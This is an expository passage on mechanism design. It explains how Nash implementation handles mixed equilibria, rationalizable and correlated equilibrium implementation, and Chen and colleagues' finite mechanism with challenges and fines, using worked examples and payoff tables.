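*Compellingness in Nash Implementation* (Chatterji, Kunimoto and Ramos, 2022) starts from an example in Jackson's 1992 paper on undominated strategies. In both states, Alice ranks a first and b second, and is indifferent between c and d. Bob ranks a > b > d > c in state 1. In state 2 he ranks b first and a second, and is indifferent between c and d. The rule selects a in state 1 and c in state 2.

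| | Bob: Left | Bob: Middle | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: Top | c | d | d |
| Alice: Centre | d | a | b |
| Alice: Bottom | d | b | a |

In state 1, Bob would deviate from c to get d, and the only pure equilibria lead to a. In state 2, Alice wants a and Bob wants b. Whenever the outcome is a, Bob can switch between Middle and Right to get b, and whenever the outcome is b, Alice can switch between Centre and Bottom to get a. When the outcome is d, at least one of them can get something better. The only pure equilibrium in state 2 is therefore Top and Left, with outcome c, so the mechanism implements the rule in pure strategies.

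Suppose that in state 2 Alice tosses a coin between Centre and Bottom, and Bob tosses one between Middle and Right. The outcome is equally likely to be a or b. Neither can do better by changing messages, so this is an equilibrium, but the correct outcome, c, never occurs. Both also prefer it to the pure equilibrium, so it is hard to see why they would settle for c.

The same coin tosses are an equilibrium in state 1, where they lead to the wrong outcome, *b*, half the time. This is less worrying because both participants would rather have *a* for certain and can get it by agreeing on a pair of messages.

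A different table would not help, because Jackson showed that every finite mechanism that implements this rule in pure strategies has a mixed equilibrium in state 2 that both people prefer to c. Chatterji and colleagues found a similar example with three people, all of whom affect the outcome. Maskin's theorem does not cover their rule, because the rule violates the no-veto-power condition. In the state with the problematic equilibrium, it selects c although two of the three people rank a first.

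### Why Ann may not dare to name her favourite

Maskin's own mechanism has a different weakness. His proof relies on anyone who dislikes the outcome being able to get their favourite by naming a high integer when reports conflict. But if the others randomise, Ann does not know whether their reports will conflict or agree. The same message may win the integer game if they conflict and count as a lone dissent if they agree.

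Suppose the garden is worth 10 to Ann, the hall 8 and the cellar 0. She names the hall and reports state θ. Cleo names the cellar and reports θ′. Ben copies Ann's message half the time and Cleo's the other half. Cleo would prefer the cellar to the hall in θ, and Ann would rank the garden first, the cellar second and the hall third in θ′.

If Ann sticks to the hall, she always gets it. When Ben copies Ann, Cleo is the lone dissenter, and the designer refuses Cleo's proposal because she would want the cellar even if the report were true. When Ben copies Cleo, Ann is the lone dissenter, and the designer grants her the hall because, according to θ′, it is worse for her than the cellar.

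If Ann instead names the garden and a high integer, she gets the garden when Ben and Cleo disagree. But when they agree on the cellar, the designer refuses her request and she gets the cellar. Switching would lower her average payoff from 8 to 5, so she does not name her favourite. In the proof, it then no longer follows that she ranks the outcome first, or that the outcome is acceptable.

Maskin and Sjostrom present a fix for three or more participants, based on a version that Maskin proposed. Each participant submits an outcome, a state, a positive integer and a list of contingent proposals, one for each outcome and state on which the others might agree. Each proposal must lie in the participant's lower contour set for that outcome and state.

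1. If everyone, or everyone but one, sends the same outcome a, the same state and the integer 1, and the remaining person also names 1, the outcome is a.
2. If the remaining person names a higher integer, the outcome is whatever their list proposes for that agreement.
3. In all other cases, whoever names the highest integer gets the outcome they named.

Ann can now name the garden and a high integer, and list the hall as her reply if the others agree on the cellar and θ′. She gets 10 or 8, depending on what Ben does, and no longer risks the cellar. In general, a participant loses nothing by listing their best permitted reply to every agreement and trying to win the integer game otherwise. Monotonicity and no veto power are therefore sufficient even when participants randomise. Each acceptable outcome still has a pure equilibrium, in which everyone names that outcome, the true state and the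 integer 1.

Maskin and Moore showed that stage mechanisms can be adapted in a similar way. But the adapted mechanisms still need an integer game, and if the others randomise over infinitely many integers, Ann can make it very likely, but not certain, that hers is the highest. Chen and colleagues use money transfers to deal with mixed equilibria in a finite mechanism. Xiong (2025), in *Börgers's Open Question Resolved*, obtains a positive result for finite mechanisms that use lotteries but do not need transferable money, although the result assumes only that participants avoid dominated strategies, in one or several rounds of elimination.

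### Acceptable outcomes that arise only by chance

Under the criterion used for the repaired mechanism, a mixed equilibrium can count as a failure, but every acceptable outcome must still arise from a pure equilibrium. Mezzetti and Renou object to this asymmetry. Under their definition, each acceptable outcome must arise with positive probability in some equilibrium, pure or mixed, and no equilibrium may produce an unacceptable outcome with positive probability. Both conditions must hold for all numerical payoffs that represent the participants' rankings.

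Their opening example shows how much this changes. The rule accepts only a in state 1 but accepts all four outcomes in state 2.

| Rank | Alice, state 1 | Bob, state 1 | Alice, state 2 | Bob, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | b | c | a | c |
| 2nd | a | a | d | d |
| 3rd | c | b | c | a |
| 4th | d | d | b | b |

Both people rank b last in state 2, so b does not fall in anyone's ranking when the state changes to 1. A pure equilibrium that led to b in state 2 would therefore still be an equilibrium in state 1, where b is unacceptable. No mechanism implements this correspondence under Maskin's definition, but the following one does under the new definition.

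| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: Top | a | b |
| Alice: Bottom | d | c |

In state 1, Alice does better with Top whatever Bob does, so Bob chooses Left and the outcome is a. State 2 has pure equilibria at a and c, and a mixed equilibrium. If each person's payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0 from best to worst, each chooses each message half the time in the mixed equilibrium, and all four outcomes are equally likely. Other payoffs change the probabilities but never reduce any of them to zero.

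The mixed equilibrium does not survive in state 1 because d has fallen in Alice's ranking. A mixed equilibrium depends on all the outcomes it can produce, so a fall in any one of them can break it. Mezzetti and Renou's necessary condition, weak set-monotonicity, therefore looks at the whole acceptable set. Write SLᵢ(x, θ) for the outcomes that i finds strictly worse than x in θ. If

Lᵢ(x, θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(x, θ′) and SLᵢ(x, θ) ⊆ SLᵢ(x, θ′) for every i and every x in F(θ),

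then F(θ) ⊆ F(θ′). Maskin monotonicity protects each acceptable outcome that has not fallen, whereas this condition protects the set only if none of its members has.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose nothing in F(θ) has fallen. We can then choose payoffs for θ′ that are the same as in θ for every outcome in F(θ) and no higher for any other. An equilibrium in θ leads only to outcomes in F(θ), so its payoffs are the same in θ′. No deviation gives a higher payoff than it did in θ, so the equilibrium is also an equilibrium in θ′.

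With at least three participants and strict rankings, weak set-monotonicity and no veto power are together sufficient for implementation. In the general mechanism, the designer does most of the randomising. If everyone sends the same message reporting state θ, the designer picks a member of F(θ) uniformly at random. A lone dissenter may propose a replacement for any member of the set, provided the replacement would be no better for them than the original if θ were the true state.

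This is enough for the top-cycle correspondence, which selects the smallest set of outcomes that each beat every outcome outside the set by majority. Suppose Ann ranks a > b > c, Ben c > a > b and Cleo b > c > a. Each outcome beats one of the others and loses to the third, so all three are acceptable. If Cleo moves c above b, then c beats both a and b and is the only acceptable outcome. Maskin monotonicity would require a to remain acceptable, since it has not fallen in anyone's ranking. Weak set-monotonicity does not require this, because b, which was also acceptable, has fallen in Cleo's ranking.

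The strict version of Pareto optimality also becomes implementable if everyone always has a single favourite and the payoffs of differently ranked outcomes are never arbitrarily close. The Borda and plurality rules still fail. In the earlier example with seven voters, both rules accepted only a at first, and a did not fall in any voter's ranking, so considering the whole set of accepted outcomes makes no difference. Social choice functions gain almost nothing either, because they always select a single outcome. Mezzetti and Renou did not look for an exact condition, which they suspected would be hard to check. In *Nash implementation by stochastic mechanisms*, Xiong (2022) later found a simple exact condition for mechanisms that use lotteries.

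### The case for insisting on pure equilibria

Mezzetti and Renou argue that a mixed strategy can describe other people's uncertainty about what someone will do, so nobody need actually randomise. They also cite experiments in which mixed equilibria predict behaviour well in some coordination games. It also seems inconsistent for a designer to worry about mixed equilibria that lead to bad outcomes but ignore those that lead to good ones.

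The inconsistency is defensible, though, because a cautious designer should count anything that might go wrong as a failure but count an outcome as a success only if people can reliably reach it. In state 2 of Mezzetti and Renou's example, b and d occur only when Alice and Bob fail to coordinate. With the payoffs above, Alice strictly prefers Top as soon as Bob is slightly more likely to choose Left than Right, and Bob then strictly prefers Left. If they adjust to each other over time, they are likely to move towards a or c. A club that wants to keep the garden reachable may not be satisfied with a mechanism that selects it only when members fail to coordinate.

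In *Irresolute mechanism design*, Korpela (2023) describes mixed equilibria as much more controversial than pure ones. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* takes a cautious approach, requiring a pure equilibrium for each acceptable outcome and also ruling out bad outcomes when participants coordinate their random choices through shared signals.

### When participants mispredict one another

Both definitions assume that people reach an equilibrium, so each person must correctly predict what the others will do, or at least with what probabilities. Rationalizable implementation drops this assumption. A message is rationalizable if it survives the repeated deletion of every message that is not a best reply to any belief about the others' remaining messages. Full implementation then requires that the combinations of rationalizable messages lead to exactly the outcomes in F(θ).

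This solves the coordination problem with correspondences. If Ann aims for the hall and Ben for the garden, one of them may still not get the venue they aimed for, but they can't end up in the cellar, which is unacceptable.

Kunimoto and Serrano (2019), in *Rationalizable Implementation of Correspondences*, found a necessary condition called uniform monotonicity. It requires that F(θ) ⊆ F(θ′) whenever, for every participant i and every x in F(θ), each lottery that is no better than x for i in θ is also no better than x for i in θ′. Like weak set-monotonicity, it applies only if no acceptable outcome has fallen in any participant's ranking. Each message that was rationalizable in θ is then still a best reply in θ′ to some belief about the messages that were rationalizable in θ, possibly with different probabilities. These messages therefore all remain rationalizable in θ′, and every outcome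 in F(θ) remains possible.

In the smallest version of their example, Alice ranks a > b > c > d in both states. Bob ranks a > c > d > b in state 1 and a > d > b > c in state 2. The rule accepts everything in state 1 but only a in state 2.

| | Bob 1 | Bob 2 | Bob 3 | Bob 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice 1 | b | b | c | d |
| Alice 2 | c | b | b | d |
| Alice 3 | b | c | b | d |
| Alice 4 | d | d | d | a |

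In state 1, every message is a best reply to something the other person might do. Among the first three rows and columns, Bob tries to get c and Alice tries to get b, so each choice makes sense if the other person makes a particular mistake. All four outcomes are therefore possible. In state 2, Bob's fourth message is best whatever Alice does, so she chooses her fourth message too, and the outcome is a. The rule is not Maskin monotonic, because neither b nor d falls in either person's ranking between states 1 and 2. It satisfies uniform monotonicity because c falls in Bob's ranking.

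In state 1 of Kunimoto and Serrano's example, Bob's payoffs are in effect 5 for a, 4 for c, 3 for d and 1 for b, and a is the only Nash equilibrium outcome, even in mixed strategies. Bob will use one of his first three messages only if he is at least two-thirds sure of getting c from it, and Alice would never choose the row that gives him c if she expected him to do so. So b, c and d are reachable only if Alice and Bob misjudge each other, which is a rather weak sense of reachable, especially when both rank a first.

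Mistaken predictions play a similar part in the general mechanism. Each participant reports a state, names a number and recommends an acceptable outcome. If the reported states agree, the numbers determine who is "king", and the designer carries out the king's recommendation. Ann is willing to recommend an outcome she dislikes because she expects Ben to be king and to recommend her favourite. Ben expects Cleo to be king and to recommend his favourite, and so on round the group. They can't all be right, but each message is a best reply given what its sender believes.

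With at least three participants, uniform monotonicity is sufficient if the rule also meets three further conditions:

- In each state, every participant has some lottery that is worse for them than all the acceptable outcomes.
- The participants never all share a favourite within the acceptable set of a different state, if that set has more than one member.
- The acceptable set in one state never contains the whole acceptable set of another.

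None of these is necessary, since the example violates all three. In *Rationalizable implementation of social choice correspondences*, Jain (2021) works with deterministic correspondences and asks which outcomes can occur with positive probability. Jain's necessary condition, r-monotonicity, is close to Kunimoto and Serrano's. It too is sufficient when there are at least three participants and some auxiliary conditions hold.

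For social choice functions, every combination of rationalizable messages must lead to the same outcome, so participants may mispredict one another's messages but not the result. Uniform monotonicity then reduces to Maskin monotonicity. Bergemann, Morris and Tercieux showed in 2011 that a strict version of Maskin monotonicity is necessary and almost sufficient for implementing functions in rationalizable strategies. This made the theories of rationalizable and Nash implementation look much more alike than they are.

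Xiong (2023), in *Rationalizable Implementation of Social Choice Functions*, gives an exact condition for social choice functions, strict event monotonicity. The difficulty arises when a participant gets their worst outcome in some state. Any change they could bring about would leave them at least as well off, so the designer should ignore them in that state. But the designer doesn't know the state, and the person to ignore may differ between states. The designer must therefore use the reports to determine whom to ignore, which is why strict event monotonicity includes repeated elimination. If nobody ever gets their worst outcome, the order of elimination no longer matters, and the condition reduces to a variant of strict Maskin monotonicity. Jain, Korpela and Lombardi (2022), in *An Iterative Approach to Rationalizable Implementation*, found another exact condition for functions, iterative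 monotonicity.

### Allowing a mechanism to have no equilibrium

Korpela proposes relaxing the definition in the opposite direction, by allowing a mechanism to have no equilibrium in states where every outcome is acceptable. The designer does not need to predict the result in those states. This helps because an equilibrium in one state restricts what the rule may do in others.

Three voters may each rank three outcomes in any strict order, which gives 216 possible states. In 204 of them, one outcome beats both of the others by majority, and the rule selects it. In the other 12, the majorities form a cycle, as in the top-cycle example, and the rule accepts all three outcomes. The rule is not monotonic over all 216 states, but it is monotonic over the 204 without a cycle, because a majority winner remains the winner if no voter moves another outcome above it.

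Korpela uses Maskin's mechanism but allows participants to report only those 204 states. If the true majorities form a cycle and everyone agrees on a false report, the outcome is the majority winner in the reported state. If nobody gained by dissenting, that outcome would not have fallen in anyone's ranking between the reported state and the true one. It would then still be the majority winner, which is impossible in a cycle. A disagreement is an equilibrium only if at least two voters rank the outcome first, but in a cycle each voter has a different favourite, so there is no equilibrium, pure or mixed.

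Mezzetti and Renou's definition also covers this rule, but it cannot handle an example from Korpela, and neither can subgame perfection or undominated equilibrium. Four people rank four options in a cycle, and all four options are acceptable. If one person leaves the group and becomes indifferent, the rule selects a single option. Nobody's strict preference has reversed, so those approaches have no test pair to use.

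The drawback is that the mechanism must allow infinitely many messages, because every finite game has at least one equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. When majority preferences form a cycle, the voters end up playing the integer game. The designer may be happy with any winner, but a group that accepts all three outcomes in order to treat its members equally may not be.

### Which mixed equilibria are worth worrying about

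Chatterji and colleagues suggest a compromise for designers who want a finite mechanism and cannot use money. They call a mixed equilibrium compelling if, compared with every pure equilibrium, it gives each participant at least as high an expected payoff and gives somebody a higher one. Under their standard, a designer must eliminate all unwanted pure equilibria and all compelling mixed ones, but can accept other mixed equilibria.

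Jackson's rule fails even this standard. But suppose we change the example slightly, so that in state 2 both people strictly prefer c to d. Alice and Bob each name a number from 0 to k:

- If both name k, the outcome is c.
- If they name the same number below k, the outcome is a.
- If both numbers are below k and Bob's is one higher than Alice's, the outcome is b. (Bob's 0 counts as one higher than Alice's k − 1.)
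- Otherwise, the outcome is d.

With k = 2, this is Jackson's table. If both people avoid k in a mixed equilibrium in state 2, each must choose all the lower numbers equally often, so a and b each occur with probability 1/k. Suppose the four outcomes, from best to worst, are worth 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 to each person. The mixed equilibrium is then worth 1.6/k, which is 0.8 when k = 2 but 0.16 when k = 10. Since c is worth 0.2, neither person has a reason to prefer randomising when k = 10. Equilibria in which they sometimes name k are not compelling either.

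The designer needs to know only a lower bound on the difference in payoff between any two outcomes, not the exact payoffs. Chatterji and colleagues extend the construction to other rules for two people under a condition that, among other things, restricts which outcomes can follow a mismatch. They have not been able to extend it to larger groups.

Their standard protects against people choosing a mixed equilibrium because they like it, but not against people ending up in one by accident. With k = 10, the mixed equilibrium leads to d 80% of the time, and both people rank d last.

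## A finite mechanism in which every report can be challenged

Chatterji and colleagues accept some unwanted mixed equilibria because, as Jackson's example shows, a finite mechanism sometimes cannot avoid them. Chen and colleagues can remove all of them, but only with lotteries and the threat of fines.

### Why Jackson's example defeats every finite mechanism

In that example, the rule selects a in state 1 and c in state 2, even though Alice and Bob both rank c and d tied for last in state 2. The rule is monotonic because Bob's ranking provides a test pair in each direction. In his ranking, b overtakes a when the state changes from 1 to 2, and d overtakes c when it changes from 2 to 1.

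In any finite mechanism that implements this rule in pure strategies, we can cross out every message that leads to c or d whatever the other person does. Some messages remain, because state 1 has an equilibrium that leads to a. For each remaining message, the other person has a remaining reply that leads to a or b.

The reduced mechanism is finite, so it has an equilibrium in state 2, possibly a mixed one. That equilibrium must give a or b some probability. Otherwise Bob could pick a message that Alice sometimes sends and switch to a reply that produces a or b against it. If we restore the crossed-out messages, neither person wants to use them, because they lead only to the two outcomes that both rank last. The full mechanism therefore has an equilibrium in state 2 that sometimes produces a or b, although the rule requires c. This argument can fail for an infinite mechanism, because the reduced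 version may have no equilibrium.

To avoid the devices that Jackson criticised in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies*, a designer must therefore also restrict the setting or the rules. Chen and colleagues restrict the setting. They assume that there are finitely many states, that each participant's payoff is the value they place on the decision plus any money they receive, and that participants rank lotteries by their expected payoff. Under these assumptions, a finite mechanism can implement a social choice function in pure and mixed Nash equilibrium if and only if the function is Maskin monotonic. The theorem holds for two or more participants and does not require the no-veto-power condition, and nobody pays a fine in equilibrium.

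### What fines can do alone

With three or more participants, fines can replace the integer game if we ignore mixed strategies. In this simpler mechanism, each participant reports only the state. Let η be more than anyone could gain from a change in the outcome.

1. If everyone reports θ, the outcome is f(θ).
2. If everyone except participant i reports θ, the outcome is i's test outcome against θ, or f(θ) if i has none. The next participant in a fixed order pays 2η.
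3. In all other cases, the outcome is the one that f assigns to the first participant's report. Everyone whose report is not the single most common one pays η.

Disagreement under rule 2 cannot be a pure equilibrium, even though the wrong person seems to pay. If Ann dissents and Ben is next in the order, Ben can save at least η by copying her. Under rule 3, somebody can likewise save η by copying the person before them. This leaves only unanimous reports, which monotonicity deals with as in Maskin's mechanism.

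Participants who randomise can still reach unwanted equilibria, as they can in a modulo game. The approach also does not extend to two people. In a 2018 talk, Chen and colleagues reported a counterexample in which asking two people only for the state is not enough, even when only pure equilibria are considered.

### The two reports

To deal with mixed strategies, the designer also asks participants about themselves. A participant's type is their payoff function, and a state is a list of everyone's types. Participant i's message has two parts:

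- rᵢ, a report of i's own type;
- sᵢ, a report of everyone's type, in which sᵢⱼ is what i says about j.

The second report can describe an impossible state. For example, if Ann's and Ben's preferences always change together, no state matches a report that only Ann's have changed.

When somebody first reports a state s, the designer uses that report to find challenges. For each type that participant j might have, the designer looks for an outcome that is strictly better than f(s) for that type, but no better than f(s) for the type s attributes to j. Let xⱼ(s, rⱼ) be the result when j reports type rⱼ. If no such outcome exists for rⱼ, xⱼ(s, rⱼ) is f(s). If several of j's types have a challenge against s, the designer gives each of them its favourite from all the outcomes found for these types.

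Chen and colleagues call this the best challenge scheme. Participants who report their true type challenge a false state whenever they can gain by it, and they never do better by reporting another type. Unlike in Maskin's mechanism, they do not have to propose an alternative. Bob's challenges in Jackson's example are as follows.

| Reported state | Outcome under the rule | Bob says he is type 1 | Bob says he is type 2 |
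|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | a | b |
| 2 | c | d | c |

An agent sometimes does equally well by lying. If the reported state is 2 and Bob really is type 2, he is indifferent between c and d. The designer therefore adds a second device, the dictator lotteries. Each type rⱼ that agent j can report has a lottery yⱼ(rⱼ), and j strictly prefers the lottery for j's true type to the others. Abreu and Matsushima had already shown that such lotteries exist. Chen and colleagues add a fine for everyone to each lottery, which makes all the lotteries worse than any ordinary outcome without changing how j ranks the lotteries.

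### The outcome and the payments

The designer draws an ordered pair of participants (i, j), with each pair equally likely, and uses j's first report to check i's second report. With probability eᵢⱼ, one of the pair's two dictator lotteries determines the outcome, and with the remaining probability the outcome is xⱼ(sᵢ, rⱼ). In symbols, with sums standing for lotteries,

h(m) = 1/(n(n − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ [eᵢⱼ × (½yᵢ(rᵢ) + ½yⱼ(rⱼ)) + (1 − eᵢⱼ) × xⱼ(sᵢ, rⱼ)].

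The value of eᵢⱼ depends on whether the reports fit together:

| eᵢⱼ | When it applies |
|---|---|
| 0 | sᵢ is a possible state, sⱼ is the same, and j does not challenge it |
| ε | sᵢ is a possible state, but sⱼ differs or j challenges sᵢ |
| 1 | sᵢ is not a possible state |

The designer chooses ε small enough that a justified challenge still benefits the challenger. An unjustified challenge always hurts the challenger, because it adds a chance of the unpleasant lotteries.

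The payments depend on what participants say about each other. Participant i receives

pᵢ(m) = Σⱼ≠ᵢ [p¹ᵢⱼ + p²ᵢⱼ],

where

- p¹ᵢⱼ = 0 if sᵢⱼ = sⱼⱼ. If these differ, it is η when sᵢⱼ = rⱼ and −η when sᵢⱼ ≠ rⱼ.
- p²ᵢⱼ = 0 if sᵢᵢ = sⱼᵢ, and −η if these differ.

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about Bob's type in their second reports. Bob then pays η. If Alice's account matches Bob's first report, she receives his payment. Otherwise, she also pays η, and the designer keeps both payments. Since η is larger than any possible gain from the outcome, the payments matter more to participants than the outcome when they choose their second reports. A participant's first report never affects their own payments.

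### Jackson's rule with fines

To see the mechanism at work, give Jackson's outcomes these money values:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob, type 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob, type 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Bob's dictator lottery is a if he says he is type 1 and b if he says he is type 2, and both people pay 4 in either case. (The "lotteries" need not be random.) Alice has only one type, so her first report conveys no information. Her lottery is a, and both people again pay 4. Let η = 4 and ε = 0.1.

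Suppose the true state is 2, so the rule requires c. The table gives the expected payoffs, Alice's first.

| Bob's first report, second report | Alice reports state 1 | Alice reports state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1, state 1 | 3, 2 | −2.75, −3.30 |
| Type 2, state 1 | 2.33, 2.28 | 5.20, −3.25 |
| Type 1, state 2 | 5.25, −3.30 | −0.05, −0.10 |
| Type 2, state 2 | −3.25, −2.80 | 0, 0 |

Both people would like to report state 1 throughout and get a. But if Alice does so, Bob can gain by admitting in his first report that he is type 2. When the designer checks Alice's report, this admission counts as a challenge and very probably gives him b, so his expected payoff rises from 2 to 2.28.

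Bob does better with an honest first report whatever else he and Alice say. The second row of the table is better for him than the first in both columns, and the fourth is better than the third. Once Alice expects him to say that he is type 2, she does better by reporting state 2, because she then either avoids a fine or receives one from Bob. Bob then has to report state 2 as well to avoid paying. In the only equilibrium, pure or mixed, both therefore report truthfully and the outcome is c. The same steps lead to a in state 1.

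Jackson's argument fails here because the possibility of a fine means that c is no longer among the worst outcomes for Alice or Bob. However, in state 2 Alice and Bob would gain 3 and 2 respectively if they could bind each other to report state 1. Like other mechanisms for Nash equilibrium, this one deters only people who deviate alone.

### The proof

In the example, Bob always does strictly better by being honest in the first report. With more types, a participant can sometimes lie about themselves harmlessly, because the lie neither creates nor prevents a challenge. The first step in the general proof is to show that if Ann lies about her own type in equilibrium, then whenever she sends that message, everybody's second report must agree with hers and nobody can challenge. Otherwise a dictator lottery would have some chance of being used, and she would do strictly better by telling the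 truth about herself.

Suppose Ann always gives her true type in her first report. Then Ben and Cleo must describe her truthfully in their second reports. If Ben were misdescribing her, he would gain at least η by switching to the truth. He would avoid a fine of η if Ann's second report about herself was true, and if it was false, he would receive η from her instead of receiving nothing or paying η. Once everyone else describes Ann in the same way, she must give that description too, or she pays a fine to each of them or to the designer.

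In Jackson's example, this is the step from Bob's honest first report to Alice's report of state 2, and then to Bob's second report.

**Reports agree.** If everybody's first report is always true, all second reports are true too. So suppose Ann sometimes lies in her first report. When she does, the others must agree with her second report. But participants randomise independently, so the others cannot adjust their messages to hers and must always report the same state, s.

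If Ann sometimes reported a different state in another message, it could differ only about Ben and Cleo, because she must always describe herself as the others do. Her report would then conflict with theirs and trigger the dictator lotteries, so Ben and Cleo would always do worse by lying in their first reports. All of Ann's second reports would therefore have to describe Ben and Cleo truthfully, which means she could not differ about them either. Hence everyone always reports s.

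**Nobody challenges.** Suppose Ann sometimes challenges the common report. The lotteries then have some chance of being used, so Ben and Cleo must always report their true types, and Ann must report hers when she challenges. A true type that can challenge gains by doing so, so Ann must always challenge. The lotteries then always have some chance of being used, so her first report is always true as well. By the first step, everyone therefore reports the true state. But nobody with true preferences can challenge the true state, because the alternative would have to be both better and no better than f(θ) for the same person. This contradicts the assumption that Ann sometimes challenges.

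If nobody can profitably challenge s, then f(s) = f(θ) by monotonicity. Since the second reports agree, there are no fines. As in Maskin's mechanism, the common report may be false, as long as the rule selects the same outcome in the reported and true states.

Chen and colleagues note that own-type reports play the same role as the integers in Maskin's mechanism, though they work differently. An integer game has no equilibrium in which people disagree because disagreement sets off a contest that nobody can settle. Here, disagreement leads people to report their own types truthfully, and these truthful reports then rule out disagreement in equilibrium.

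A shorter message is enough if there are at least three participants and every combination of types is a possible state. Each participant then reports a single state, without having to describe their own type twice, and the designer compares what they say about their own type with what the others say about it.

### When several outcomes are acceptable

For a correspondence, each participant also names an outcome that is acceptable in the state they report. If all participants, or all but one, name the same outcome, that outcome is in force. Otherwise the first participant's choice is in force.

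Suppose the hall and the garden are both acceptable in state s, but only the hall is acceptable in the true state. Everyone reports s. Ann, who comes first in the order, names the hall half the time and the garden half the time, while Ben and Cleo make different choices. Somebody can challenge the outcome when it is the garden, but not when it is the hall. The mechanism therefore uses the dictator lotteries only some of the time, so Ann could safely lie about her type whenever she names the hall. The previous proof fails because the truth about Ann no longer has to spread.

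Chen and colleagues deal separately with challenges by others and challenges by Ann herself.

If Ben can challenge the garden, Ann pays an extra η whenever she has named the outcome in force and he challenges it. She would do better to name the hall every time. This remedy needs at least one outcome that is safe from challenges. If every outcome that ever comes into force is open to a challenge, the lotteries are always in play. Everybody's first report is then true, the true state spreads to all the second reports, and no challenge is possible after all. (The designer doubles the payments for inconsistent reports, so the extra fine does not tempt anyone to misreport the state.)

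The case is harder when only Ann's own preferences supply a test pair against the garden. The designer now includes pairs in which a participant checks their own report, so Ann can use her first report to challenge the outcome she has named. She pays no fine for this, because she could avoid a fine by hiding her type in the first report, which must be truthful for the mechanism to work.

Only Ann, the first participant, can be the only person who named the outcome in force. If she sometimes named an outcome that she then challenged, and sometimes one that she did not, she would have to be indifferent between the results. The designer prevents such ties by adjusting the challenge outcomes slightly, so that no type is indifferent between a challenge outcome and an outcome the rule might select. Ann would therefore have to challenge herself every time her choice was in force. The lotteries would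 then still apply, which leads to the same contradiction as before.

The resulting theorem applies when there are at least three participants and finitely many acceptable outcomes in each state. A finite mechanism can then fully implement the correspondence, with mixed strategies included, if and only if the correspondence is Maskin monotonic. For each acceptable outcome, there is a pure equilibrium in which everyone tells the truth and names that outcome, and no equilibrium ever produces an unacceptable one. By contrast, a finite mechanism that Mezzetti and Renou published in 2012 requires only that mixed equilibria exist. It also requires a person whose best outcome, among all those the correspondence ever selects, is acceptable in every state.

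The mechanism also removes most of the danger that arises when players aim for different equilibria. If Ann, Ben and Cleo all report the true state but disagree about the venue, the outcome is still a venue that the rule accepts, so they can't end up in the cellar. Ann has an advantage, though, because her choice prevails when all three name different venues.

For two participants, Chen and colleagues obtain only weak implementation. "All but one" is then a single person, so the designer cannot use agreement among the others to protect an outcome from someone who wants a different one.

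### Smaller fines and small doubts

Under the basic mechanism, people may face very large fines. Chen and colleagues show that, for social choice functions with at least three participants, the fines can be as small as the designer likes, provided the function satisfies a stricter version of monotonicity. In this version, the test outcomes are lotteries over decisions, with no money attached.

They borrow Abreu and Matsushima's method of dividing the outcome among many reports, and the number of reports grows as the fines shrink. If a change of outcome can be worth nearly 100 to somebody and the designer wants all payments to stay below 3, each participant must report everyone's types more than 100 times. The students who failed to follow this kind of reasoning through lists of 8 or 12 colours would probably do no better with this mechanism.

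The small-payment result also extends to two people if some outcome is always the worst for both. In Jackson's example, c is such an outcome, so tiny fines are enough to implement even that rule once Alice and Bob care about money.

Another result for functions concerns participants who are slightly unsure of the state. In a finite mechanism, any limit of their equilibrium strategies as the doubts vanish must be an equilibrium when participants know the state. Every such equilibrium leads to f(θ), so the outcome must approach f(θ) as the doubts vanish.

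This argument works only because the mechanism controls mixed equilibria. John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that when people are slightly unsure of one another's preferences, their pure strategies can produce almost the same behavior as a mixed equilibrium of the game in which preferences are known. A designer who worries about such uncertainty therefore cannot dismiss mixed equilibria on the ground that people don't deliberately randomize.

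Chen and colleagues prove these extensions one at a time. They do not state a theorem for correspondences with small payments or small doubts.

### Shared signals and learning

The proof above assumes that participants randomise independently. If they could all see the same coin toss, they might switch together between two false reports and still agree every time. A correlated equilibrium, which allows for this, is a probability distribution over everybody's messages such that a participant who knows the distribution, but is told only their own message, never gains by sending a different one. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so it is harder for the designer to rule out all the bad correlated equilibria than all the bad Nash equilibria.

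*Correlated equilibrium implementation* shows that monotonicity is still enough. In its mechanism for functions, each participant reports the whole state twice. The fines are tied to challenges, and it no longer matters whether the second reports agree:

- Ann pays 2η if somebody else's account of their own type challenges her second report.
- Ann pays η if somebody else's account of *her* type would challenge it.
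- Ann pays a very small amount if she misdescribes another participant who is challenging their own report, or if her description of that participant wrongly implies such a challenge.

By monotonicity, if Ann reports a state with the wrong outcome, somebody's true type has a challenge against it. If that person is Ben, Ann can avoid the largest fine by reporting the true state. If only Ann's own type has a challenge, the small fine gives the others a reason to describe her correctly, and their descriptions then cost her η, so she again does better by reporting the truth.

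The theorem for functions holds with two or more participants. A matching theorem for correspondences holds with three or more, and monotonicity is again necessary and sufficient. The paper states this second result for finite mechanisms, but in its construction participants report how likely the others are to challenge themselves, and they can report any number from 0 to 1. The construction is therefore infinite as written, though it contains no integer game.

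The main attraction of correlated equilibrium is that people may reach it without much strategic reasoning. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed in 2000 that if players of a repeated game follow a simple rule called regret matching, their pattern of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. After T rounds, a player's regret for not having used message m′ is

R(m′) = (1/T) × Σₜ [payoff from m′ against the others' messages in round t − payoff actually received in round t].

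In the next round, the player chooses among the messages with positive regret, each with probability proportional to its regret. The player only needs to know what each message would have earned, and does not have to predict what the other players will do.

*Correlated equilibrium implementation* tests this with a simulated buyer and seller. The good is worth 12 or 20 to the buyer and costs the seller 2 or 8. The price should be 6 if the value and cost are both low, and 10 otherwise. In the simulated state, the value is 12 and the cost is 8. If the buyer and seller both report that the cost is low, the seller loses 2 by selling at 6. Her challenge is to sell half a unit for 3, which loses her only 1. If her cost were 2, she would earn 4 from the full sale and 2 from the half, so she would not want to challenge.

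The simulated traders start by choosing messages at random.

| Mechanism | Rounds until they settle on the right messages |
|---|---|
| The new mechanism | About 200 |
| Chen and colleagues' mechanism | Typically 2,500 or more |
| The same mechanism with the dictator lotteries always slightly active | About 5,000 |

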